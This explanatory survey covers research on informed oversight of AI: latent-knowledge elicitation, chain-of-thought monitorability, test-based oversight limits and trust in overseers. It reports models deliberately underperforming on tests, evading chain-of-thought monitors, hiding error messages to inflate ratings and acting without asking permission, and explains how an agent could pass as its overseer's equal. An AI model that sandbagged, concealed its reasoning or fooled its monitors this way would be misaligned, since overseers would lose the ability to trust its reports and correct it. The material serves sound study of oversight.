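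How serious this problem is depends on what the overseer needs to establish. If she wants an output that comes from some hidden *x*, an honest agent can show her the *x*, and she can check it with one query. The Sudoku case works the same way, because the agent could show the whole grid. But an honest agent has nothing to show her that would prove its output comes from no such *x*, just as an author can't produce a document proving that she didn't copy her story from an earlier one. Arbital considers making the agent generate its output by a provably random procedure, which would rule out a planted *x*, but doubts that this extends far beyond the example. It's hard to see what generating a surgical plan this way would mean.

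### Attempts to give the overseer what she lacks

Christiano considered three repairs in 2016 and found none adequate. The most direct is to let the overseer read the agent's computation. This would work in the query model, since the record would include a query about *zxx*. For an AI model it works in some cases. The overseer can check which story the model opened if it used an external database, but if the model memorised the story in training, the copying takes place somewhere in a vast set of numbers that she can't interpret.

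A second model could interpret the agent's act and explain it to the overseer, but that model also has to be trained. If the overseer rewards explanations that seem complete to her, she is again judging something she can't check, because an explanation may seem complete even when it omits the crucial fact. The explainer knows things about its own output that she doesn't, so the informed oversight problem recurs when she trains the explainer.

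The remaining repair is to have the agent explain itself and to reward the sum of two scores, one for the act and one for how informative the explanation is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes how these scores conflict. In the plagiarism case, using invented numbers, a copied story with no explanation scores 9 for the story and 0 for the explanation. If the agent admits the copying, the story's score drops to 2 and the admission scores 5, for a total of 7, so the agent does better by staying silent. The overseer could triple the reward for explanations, so that admitting the copying scores 2 + 15 = 17. But an honest, average story with a dull explanation might then score 6 + 3 = 9, so the agent would do best by plagiarising in order to confess.

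Saunders's own fix is to score the act as it seemed *before* the explanation, and to reward an explanation only for what is new to the overseer. The first time the agent confesses to a trick, it keeps the 9 for the story and also gets a reward for the information. When it tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and lowers the score. Since the agent is rewarded separately for each act, saving the trick for later doesn't increase its current reward.

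This removes the conflict between the two scores, but it works only if each explanation helps the overseer with later acts. In the query model it doesn't, because learning one *x* gives her no information about the next. Saunders also expects training to be harder, because each type of explanation is rewarded only once. And there may be a period when the agent is misaligned and nobody can tell, because it can already deceive the overseer but can't yet explain the deception well enough for her to understand it.

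Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes penalties instead. The overseer may be unable to find the key evidence reliably, but if she has even a small chance of finding it, a large enough penalty would make the forbidden act a loss for the agent on average. If she catches one copied story in a thousand, the penalty must be more than a thousand times what the agent gains by copying. The scheme requires an estimate of the chance of detection and an agent that understands the penalty well enough to act on it. If the chance were one in 10¹⁸, no training run would ever contain an example of the penalty, so the agent would have to be deterred by a penalty it had never received.

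### Knowing whatever the agent knows

These failures suggest that an overseer needs to know everything the agent works out, as well as everything it observes. Christiano later tried to define this kind of knowledge in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), where he asks what it would take for an overseer to *epistemically dominate* an agent.

No overseer could meet a requirement to be more accurate than the agent about everything, because even a true fact can move a sensible person's estimate in the wrong direction. For example, a physician who learns that her patient is an athlete rightly expects a better recovery. If this athlete recovers poorly, an observer who didn't know that fact would have made a closer estimate.

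Christiano therefore defines domination from a third party's point of view, which in this setting is the principal's. Write E for the principal's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the agent's. The overseer dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[*X* | Φ] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ].

Whatever the principal learns about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, its estimate of *X* is its best guess at the overseer's estimate. If the board hears that the physician gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery and the robot gives 30%, it settles on 80%, because it thinks the physician has already taken account of anything useful in the robot's opinion.

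An overseer like this would solve the plagiarism case, because she would know where the story came from if the agent did. The rest of the argument for superior knowledge then holds again. When the agent prefers one act because the overseer scores it higher, a principal who trusts her estimate over the agent's has no reason to think the other act was better.

The definition depends on what it means for a program to know something it hasn't said. Asking it isn't enough, since it may not answer honestly. Christiano requires the overseer to dominate every set of beliefs that one could reasonably read into the agent's behaviour. For example, one can infer from a chess program's moves which positions it believes are winning. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say that it knows the number is prime. The beliefs must come from the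 program's computation, not from the work of interpreting it. A program that always prints "yes" doesn't know a theorem just because "yes" happens to be the right answer.

This makes the standard very demanding. Suppose a program searches through millions of simple rules, keeps the one that best predicted past cases, and applies it to new ones. People would have reason to trust its predictions without understanding the rule, so an overseer who ignored the rule would be missing something. Or suppose a program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. It arguably knows what Alice and Bob, who are in the room, will do, although nothing in it refers to them. The overseer would have to work out what they will do from the simulated atoms.

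No fixed overseer could dominate every possible agent, because there is no limit to how sophisticated an agent's beliefs can be. Christiano instead wanted a family of overseers that grow with the agent and stay only slightly more powerful than it. In practice, they could use the agent's own computation as a hint. He hoped that amplification, which strengthens an overseer with AI assistants, might produce such overseers. But he wrote that none of the practical versions he listed was likely to succeed without some further mechanism.

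Domination also depends on the principal's trust, which could be mistaken, as Christiano accepts. He argues that if people no longer expect an agent to trick its overseer, their original argument for worrying has lost its force, even if they don't *know* that the agent will fail. That is a reasonable aim for a researcher, but a hospital board would also want to know whether its expectations were sound, and the definition gives it no way to check. If the board knows even one relevant fact that the physician lacks, it can't regard her as dominating.

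### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, posed the problem for a single model. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

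The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This is *latent knowledge*, which the model uses but doesn't report. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case. They also think it would be unnecessarily dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system can find ways around them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

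To do this, developers would train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

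| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and looks safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which can't appear in the training data because the labellers would get it wrong. If they make such mistakes even occasionally, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues then considered richer data and ways of favouring honest reporters, and found a counterexample to each. By a counterexample they mean a possible way for the method to fail, which need not be likely. But a developer couldn't tell from the training results which reporter it had.

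They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Early that year the Alignment Research Center ran a competition for solutions, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. None of the proposals solved the problem.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests asking instead whether the diamond appears on camera *for the normal reason*. In ordinary footage, the picture stays the same because light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but that explanation no longer applies. An overseer who could detect this change wouldn't need to know what the thief had done or translate the model's concepts into her own. The plan requires a precise account of what an explanation is, a test of whether an explanation covers a new case,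 and a way of finding explanations. The post concedes a good chance that no method can do the last of these.

### Reading what a model writes

Many current models, unlike the agents in Christiano's 2016 examples, write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that precedes an answer or an action. People or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. If the model writes that it will reuse the plot of an old story, the overseer learns the fact she was missing. OpenAI relies heavily on this and monitors the full records of its most capable models' work inside the company, including their chains of thought.

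However, a chain of thought is text the model produces, not a record of how it computes. A model that has memorised a story may reproduce it without writing anything about its source. In 2025, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called monitoring chains of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra.

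OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it, which makes it harder to learn what the model can do. It could also sometimes evade them on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical document as finding lower monitorability across most lengths of output.

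The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol. It also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model does more of its processing internally, where it is harder to read. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this design, so it's unclear how much of the increase the design explains.

OpenAI says that most of the evasion happened because testers told the model to evade, and that the company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within innocent-looking text. Without such a code, a model that needs to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task can't easily hide a harmful plan for that task. OpenAI infers that the danger is probably confined mostly to tasks that take little reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring, but the set of such tasks will grow if models learn to do more without writing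 out their reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but the loss of visibility makes the evidence harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of the model's work on OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour, based on its chain of thought. On a set of hacking exercises, Sol speculated about contacting other agents in 43% of a sample of its reasoning records, compared with under 4% for Astra. Astra's lower results on both measures could mean that it misbehaves less, or that it has the same inclinations and writes less about them.

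Tests of a model's behaviour are more convincing on this point. OpenAI planted targets outside the assigned task in its hardest hacking exercises. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none, so the improvement is probably not just that Astra's reasoning reveals less. But an overseer reads chains of thought to learn what she can't tell from behaviour, and OpenAI warns that a clean result on two planted targets is weak evidence about other situations. It concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

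### Reading what a model computes

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, notes that the usual way to find out what a model believes is still some version of asking it. The obvious alternative is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. These could reveal what the model believes even when it answers falsely.

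There is evidence that this can work in simple cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then used questions without Bob to fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the true answer from a model's activations. When the models answered falsely for Bob, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it. This is a small version of the vault problem, and the probe behaved more like a direct translator than a human simulator. But the researchers knew the right answers and had planted the errors themselves, and nothing in training had pushed the models to hide what they knew.

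Christiano is much more pessimistic about larger models. He returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he writes that people can't tell from a model's activations when it has failed. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He says even optimists usually expect monitoring to fail at some point, when people with AI advice they can't fully trust no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out.

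ARC now wants to explain mechanically why a network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations. For example, the explanation might show that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training. The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

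The work is still far from a model like Astra. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a contest in which entrants analyze simple networks filled with random numbers to estimate their outputs. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a difficulty that would remain even if the methods scaled up. A search for explanations will naturally devote its limited resources to whatever makes the model perform well. If a model is only behaving well until it gets a chance to pursue other goals, that fact may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so the search could miss it. ARC claimed in a 2026 reply that it had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. Christiano thinks that if the bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

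## What an overseer with partial knowledge can and cannot establish

None of the methods described so far gives an overseer everything the agent knows, so real overseers will have partial knowledge. Their verdicts can't depend on differences they don't perceive. Mahran's partition theory describes the consequences for an overseer who tests an agent by sending it inputs and reading its replies.

### Why a test sets a floor but no ceiling

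Take four worked solutions to arithmetic problems, a cut-down version of Mahran's own example.

| | Valid reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer 7 | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
| Final answer 9 | Solution 3 | Solution 4 |

Overseer A reads only the final answer, so it can tell solutions 1 and 2 from solutions 3 and 4, but it can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, A sends the agent a solution and accepts any reply it can't tell apart from that solution. If A sends solution 2, it accepts either 1 or 2. Mahran proves that if the agent passed any other test A can grade, A would learn nothing more about which differences the agent perceives.

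Suppose an agent can tell all four solutions apart and knows that A reads only final answers. The agent can reply with 1 when A sends solution 2, and with 3 when A sends 4. A accepts every reply. An agent that read only final answers could have given the same replies, so A can't tell the better informed agent from an equal. This works for any agent whose partition is finer than its overseer's, because each of the agent's groups lies inside one of the overseer's groups. The agent therefore always knows which of the overseer's groups a solution belongs to and can base its reply on that alone.

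Now suppose another agent reads only the reasoning. It can't tell 1 from 3, so it must give both the same reply. A wants a 7 for one and a 9 for the other, and no reply has both, so the agent fails at least once if A tries both inputs. In general, an agent that misses a distinction its overseer draws will fail the echo test once the overseer has tried both inputs. The two results differ because an agent can ignore a difference it perceives but can't respond to one it doesn't.

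If the overseer has probed every input, a pass shows that the agent draws at least all the distinctions the overseer draws. An agent that perceives far more would also pass, so a pass puts no upper limit on the agent's ability. A failure is harder to interpret. If the agent was doing its best, it has confused two inputs that the overseer can tell apart, but an agent that wanted to look weak could fail on purpose. Treating failure as a sign of concealment can cast suspicion on honest, weaker agents and miss an agent that successfully poses as the overseer's equal, because that agent never fails.

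The same reasoning applies to *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. If an agent exactly reproduces the behaviour of a weaker one, no overseer can tell them apart from their replies. A developer who argues from test results alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must therefore assume that the model cooperated. An agent can also perceive a difference without being competent. For example, a program that copies its input passes the echo test even if it can't do arithmetic.

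In practice, sandbagging is rarely exact, and developers can do more than read replies. Mahran cites experiments in which Tice and others (2025) added random noise to the numbers inside AI models. Models told to underperform scored significantly better with some noise in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the underlying skill. These results are consistent with the theory, which covers tests of an unchanged agent, but they show that developers may be able to get around the limit by altering the model.

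### Self-reports and pooled overseers

We could also ask an overseer what it misses, but its answer has the same limit. Overseer A gives the same report whether it has just seen solution 1 or solution 2, so the report can't show that they differ. Someone who perceives the difference would have to point it out.

Self-reports are even less useful when the agent has something to hide. Testing the agent on both inputs will expose a false claim that it can perceive a difference between them. But an agent that does perceive the difference can deny it and act as if the inputs were the same to it, and no test of its behaviour will refute the denial.

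Adding a different overseer helps more. Overseer C reads only the reasoning, so C separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. C isn't better informed than A, since each sees a difference that the other misses. Together they can tell all four solutions apart, because A can tell 1 from 3 and 2 from 4, while C can tell 1 from 2 and 3 from 4. Either can distinguish the remaining pairs.

The agent that answered 2 with 1 now fails, because C notices the change in the reasoning. If it stops pretending and passes, it shows that it can read reasoning, which A alone could never have established. If it keeps pretending, it looks just like an honest agent that can't read reasoning. Pooling has raised the lower bound on the agent's ability, but there is still no upper bound.

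An extra overseer adds distinctions only if it can tell apart a pair that none of the others can. A second copy of A adds none, although averaging its judgements with the first copy's might reduce random error. Mahran cites evidence that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a large panel of AI judges may distinguish hardly any more pairs than a single judge.

The theory also covers an overseer who reads several records of one agent's work. Suppose the agent writes the reasoning text but can't control the final answer. If the true situation is 2, the agent can write valid-looking reasoning that makes the overseer conclude it is situation 1. It can't make situation 2 look like situation 3, because the answer is still 7, which rules out 3. In general, if the overseer checks the records against each other and the agent's tampering doesn't change the other records,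 the agent can hide exactly those differences that only the record it controls would have revealed.

Reading a chain of thought more closely can't remove this limit, but a log that the model can't write to might. Mahran also cites a test in which a monitor read the reasoning and answers of sandbagging models. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. It still caught most of them, so the models were far from exploiting all the freedom the theory allows.

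### Where the assumptions fail

Mahran's proofs assume that an agent always gives the same reply to the same input. An agent that picks its replies at random can pass by luck. If it can't tell 1 from 3, its chance of passing on both is at most 1/4, which it reaches by answering 7 or 9 with equal probability. The overseer can make a lucky pass unlikely by trying both inputs five times, which lowers the chance to at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

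They also assume that the agent remembers nothing between probes. An agent with a memory might give different replies to 1 and 3 because one came after the other, so the argument that it must fail no longer holds. The gap is substantial because many AI agents keep notes on their work.

The remaining simplification is the sharp boundary between groups. An agent with a faint sense that 1 and 3 differ might get them right slightly more often than chance, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to such cases.

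Even where the assumptions hold, exposure is guaranteed only if the overseer tries both inputs of a confused pair, and nobody can try every possible text. The result about passing as an equal shows only that a suitable way of replying exists. The agent would still have to know how its overseer perceives things and be able to work out the replies. The theory is therefore better evidence about what tests can prove than about what current models do, and Mahran's predictions about real models are still untested.

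### Training on what the overseer sees

An overseer's blind spots do more damage when its judgements also train the agent. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem for training on human feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, a person compares two records of an agent's work and tends to prefer the one she believes is worth more. She sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from her beliefs. The training algorithm is designed as if she saw everything, so it learns how good the work *looks* to her and trains the agent to maximise that.

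Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The numbers here are invented. The installation works half the time. A working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because the user discovers it later. By default, a successful installation leaves an empty log, but so does a failure if the assistant hides the error. When the user sees an empty log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so she values it at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6. The assistant can also prove a success by printing a long report, but having to read it reduces the value to her by 1, from 10 to 9.

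| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors, leaves the log empty on success | 5 | 3.8 |
| Shows errors, prints a long report on success | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hides errors, leaves the log empty on success | 4 | 7.6 |
| Hides errors, prints a long report on success | 3.5 | 8.3 |

The user ranks the policies in exactly the reverse of their true order, so training selects the worst one. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, where the agent makes the user overrate its work by more than she otherwise would. They call the long report *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to stop her from underrating its work. If the software prevented the agent from hiding errors, training would still prefer the wasteful report to the empty log.

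Lang and colleagues prove that when what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, the policy that looks best to her is either truly optimal or has at least one of these faults. The result depends on her not knowing the policy. If she knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly, her average rating would be correct, but they call that case unrealistic.

Telling the algorithm what the user believes would help it interpret her ratings, but may not be enough to determine how she values each outcome. In the example, she rates an empty log at 7.6 because she thinks there is an 80% chance of a successful installation, worth *x*, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, worth *y*. Even given those probabilities, the algorithm has only one equation, 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 7.6, with two unknowns. The true values of 10 and −2 fit, but so do 7 and 10, which would make a hidden failure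 better than a success.

Lang and colleagues show that this kind of ambiguity disappears in some settings but can allow arbitrarily bad behaviour in others. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs improved results in their small experiments, where those beliefs were known. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this approach. In practice, someone must find out what the evaluators believe, and a mistake would lead the algorithm to misinterpret every rating.

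### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far the agent has known things that the overseer doesn't, but an overseer can have private information too, as in the file-deletion example. Garber and colleagues devised that example to extend *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where the only private information is the human's knowledge of her own preferences.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can defer less to a user when she learns more. A variant of the file-deletion example, with invented numbers, shows why. The computer runs version 1.0, 2.0 or 2.1, the code is legacy or modern, and all six combinations are equally likely. Only the assistant sees the code, and its requests for permission don't reveal whether the code is legacy or modern. Not running the code is worth 0.

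| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −1 | −10 |
| Version 2.0 | +1 | +10 |
| Version 2.1 | +5 | −8 |

At first, the user can tell version 1.0 from the two newer ones but can't tell those two apart. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for her to approve on a newer version, which gives an average payoff of about 1.33. Then she learns to tell 2.0 from 2.1. If the assistant still always asks, she does best to approve only on version 2.0, which raises the average to about 1.83. The pair do better still, averaging 2.5, if the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, even though this does slight harm on version 1.0. The assistant then acts without permission half the time.

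Restricting what the *assistant* knows can also make it defer less, and so can letting it exchange limited messages with the user. More information for either party never lowers the best average result, so within the model the loss of deference is acceptable. A developer who doubts that the assistant shares the user's goals might accept a lower average result to keep the user's veto.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a different failure, in which the human could intervene but chooses not to look. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this from the floor. The grab is worth +430 to her on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't.

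The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it if the robot asked. The robot expects her approval, and asking would lose time worth 100, so it doesn't ask. It grabs the item even though it knows about the danger and the operator could have stopped it.

Tong works out when this happens. The operator won't look if she thinks the chance of a hazard is at most 430 ÷ (430 + 840), or about 34%. The robot doesn't know whether she cares enough about such accidents to want the grab stopped. Asking would be worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%, and she would act on the request. The region of avoidable harm is where she thinks a hazard too unlikely to check, but the chance that she would want the grab stopped is high enough to make asking worthwhile.

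The robot and the operator can solve this by agreeing that the robot will ask only when it has found a hazard. A request then means the robot has found a hazard, so the operator's earlier estimate no longer matters. She stops the grab, and the team loses 100 instead of an expected 840. If there is a 50% chance that she is the kind of operator who would stop it, the agreement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average.

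Without an agreement, the operator may still learn from experience. When a bracket has collapsed, 90% of grabs cause an accident she can see, so she would soon revise her estimate, but only after an accident. A robot that asks only about hazards could also teach her what its requests mean, even if she ignored the first one. All of this depends on the robot sharing her goals. A robot with something to hide has no reason to ask, and she learns nothing from the requests of a robot that asks about everything.

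### Specialists who can rule out answers

Some tasks need knowledge from several fields, and no single expert can judge the result. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposed a way to use experts who can judge only their own field. Suppose an AI system diagnoses patients by choosing among *K* diseases, each from a different specialty. For each patient, a specialist chosen at random judges whether the disease belongs to her field. A cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing which disease the patient has.

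A "no" shows that the AI was wrong if it chose the disease that she ruled out. If it chose another, it may be right or wrong. But because the organisers pick specialists at random, a wrong choice matches the ruled-out disease with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The AI's accuracy can therefore be estimated as

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2),

where *q* is the share of "no" cases in which it avoided the ruled-out disease. With four options and *q* = 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

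"No" answers carry less information than full diagnoses, so the organisers need more of them. To reach the same precision, they need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* "no" answers for each full diagnosis, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is just under four with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested this on collections of questions with known answers, from which they generated the specialists' replies. On the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, they estimated a model's accuracy at 77.97% from a mix of full and "no" answers, the same as from all the full answers. The method was less reliable on a harder task with little data, sorting 496 company reports into 16 industries. "No" answers alone gave an estimate of 10.75%, against 19.35% from full answers, and the estimates varied widely between runs. With 3,269 reports,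 the estimates were 26.60% from "no" answers and 21.67% from full answers. In a separate experiment, they used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI models, and the results beat hand-designed systems on three tests.

This is pooling in the partition sense. Each specialist separates only her own field from everything else, but together they can identify the right option. It works only if the right option is on the list, since every specialist will say "no" to a disease that belongs to nobody's field. Real specialists also make mistakes, which the formula magnifies. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points. Even a perfect estimate would describe the AI's average accuracy, which helps in deciding whether to deploy it but not whether to stop a particular act.

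### Adjusting caution to results

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a method that does decide on individual acts. At each step, a strong agent offers several possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers also scores every action. The system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default, then picks the action with the highest value of

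usefulness − *λ* × total difference.

The number *λ* sets how cautious the system is, and the system adjusts it after every action. *λ* rises in proportion to 1 − *α* after a harmful action and falls in proportion to *α* after a harmless one, where *α* is the rate of harm people are willing to accept. With *α* at 5%, one harmful action raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of harm can exceed *α* by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

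In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, and the quickest fix was the default. Half the time, it had instructions to hide a security hole in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. Each saw the fixes and four random files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Chosen fixes with a security hole | Problems solved |
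|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weak overseers kept the stronger agent close to the target, but with a target of 5%, the system solved only slightly more problems than the default did. The trade-off was better in a text-based game with moral choices. With a target of 10%, violations occurred 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% without oversight, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

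However, the system has to find out after each action whether it did harm. Overman and Bayati knew which fixes contained a hole because they had put the holes there. An overseer with partial knowledge might never find out. If half of the holes stayed undiscovered, the system would keep the *discovered* rate at 5% while the true rate was about 10%. If nobody discovered any, *λ* would keep falling until the overseers' concerns no longer counted.

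The proof also requires the overseers to give every other action a total score difference above zero. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, the action carries no penalty, however high *λ* is. Overman and Bayati point out that a method for limiting the long-run rate of harm is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

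## Trusting an overseer whose knowledge cannot be checked

Suppose the chief physician approves an unusual operation by the robot for reasons the board can't follow. The board must decide whether to rely on her judgment. Asking her how far to trust her doesn't help much, because her account of her own limits rests on the same knowledge the board can't check. Ignoring every approval it can't follow would be safe only if doing nothing were safe, and the board would then gain little from her expertise.

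### Deferring on every decision

The simplest rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt her opinion as soon as you learn it. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, point out that this rule fails if the expert may doubt whether her opinion deserves deference. If you know that you should follow her opinion and she doubts it, you can't adopt all of her opinions.

They propose *total trust* instead: whenever the principal learns that the overseer expects a quantity to be at least *t*, the principal expects at least *t* too. If the board hears that the physician expects an operation to give a patient at least ten more years, the board must expect at least ten. With E for the principal's expectations and E₁ for the overseer's, the condition is

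E[*X* | E₁[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

for every quantity *X* and every number *t*. Christiano's epistemic domination is stricter, because it requires the principal's estimate to match the overseer's.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every decision to an overseer exactly when the principal totally trusts the overseer. If total trust holds, the principal expects the overseer's choice in any decision to do at least as well as any option the principal could pick. If it fails, there is some decision that the principal should keep. Suppose the board expects only eight more years from an operation, given that the physician expects at least ten. The alternative is a drug that is sure to give 9.99 years. Assume the physician's estimates for the operation never fall between 9.99 and 10, so she chooses it exactly when she expects at least ten years. In those cases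 the board expects only eight, so it would prefer the drug.

This half of the proof requires only a choice between a gamble and a sure alternative. Therefore, if any act at all may be submitted to an overseer, one who can only approve or veto acts must be trusted as much as one who runs everything.

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to AI in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* and give a small example, adapted here to the hospital. A patient has condition A or condition B, and the board thinks each equally likely. Treatment 1 is worth +1 if she has A and −1 if she has B, and treatment 2 is the reverse. If the board chooses for itself, either treatment is worth 0 on average.

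| True condition | Overseer's probabilities | Expects from treatment 1 | Expects from treatment 2 | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 80%, B 20% | +0.6 | −0.6 | Treatment 1 |
| B | A 10%, B 90% | −0.8 | +0.8 | Treatment 2 |

The overseer is never certain, but she always picks the right treatment, so the board gets 1 by delegating. Dorst and colleagues describe the opposite case, an "anti-expert" who always assigns 80% probability to the false condition. The board would lose 1 every time it delegated to her.

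Even if both overseers tell the board that condition A is 80% likely, the board should follow only one of them, because of what it already believes about how each overseer's statements relate to the facts. The theorem shows what the board is committed to if it trusts an overseer, but it doesn't give the board a reason to trust one.

### Deferring on some decisions

The board could also hand over only some decisions. In the rain bet of Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks rain is 50% likely. She will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price *x* that she doesn't yet know. Her adviser's probability of rain is either 60% or 40%. She considers him so underconfident that she becomes certain of rain if he gives 60% and certain of dry weather if he gives 40%.

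If the bet costs 0.5, she expects to gain nothing on average by choosing for herself. The adviser would accept only when he gives rain a 60% chance, which is when it rains, so delegating is worth 0.25 on average. If the bet costs 0.9, he refuses it even when she would be certain of winning, but without his advice she would refuse it too. If it costs 0.2, both always accept. She never does worse by delegating than by choosing for herself, even though she disagrees with him about how likely rain is.

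*Local Trust* uses a similar case to argue that it is sometimes better to hear an expert's forecast and decide for yourself than to let her decide for you. You would let a good forecaster bet on rain for you, but when she says 75% you might settle on 70%, because you know she is a little overconfident at that level. A hospital board could likewise hear a physician's opinion and then decide for itself, if it knows that she tends to exaggerate.

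In the rain bet, the adviser and the principal want the same thing. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may differ, unlimited delegation requires near-perfect agreement. Once the principal learns what the delegate believes and values, the delegate must share every strict preference the principal then has between two acts. If it doesn't share one, the principal would be wrong to let it choose between those acts. The proof assumes that both parties maximise expected value, the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values, and the range of possible acts is wide.

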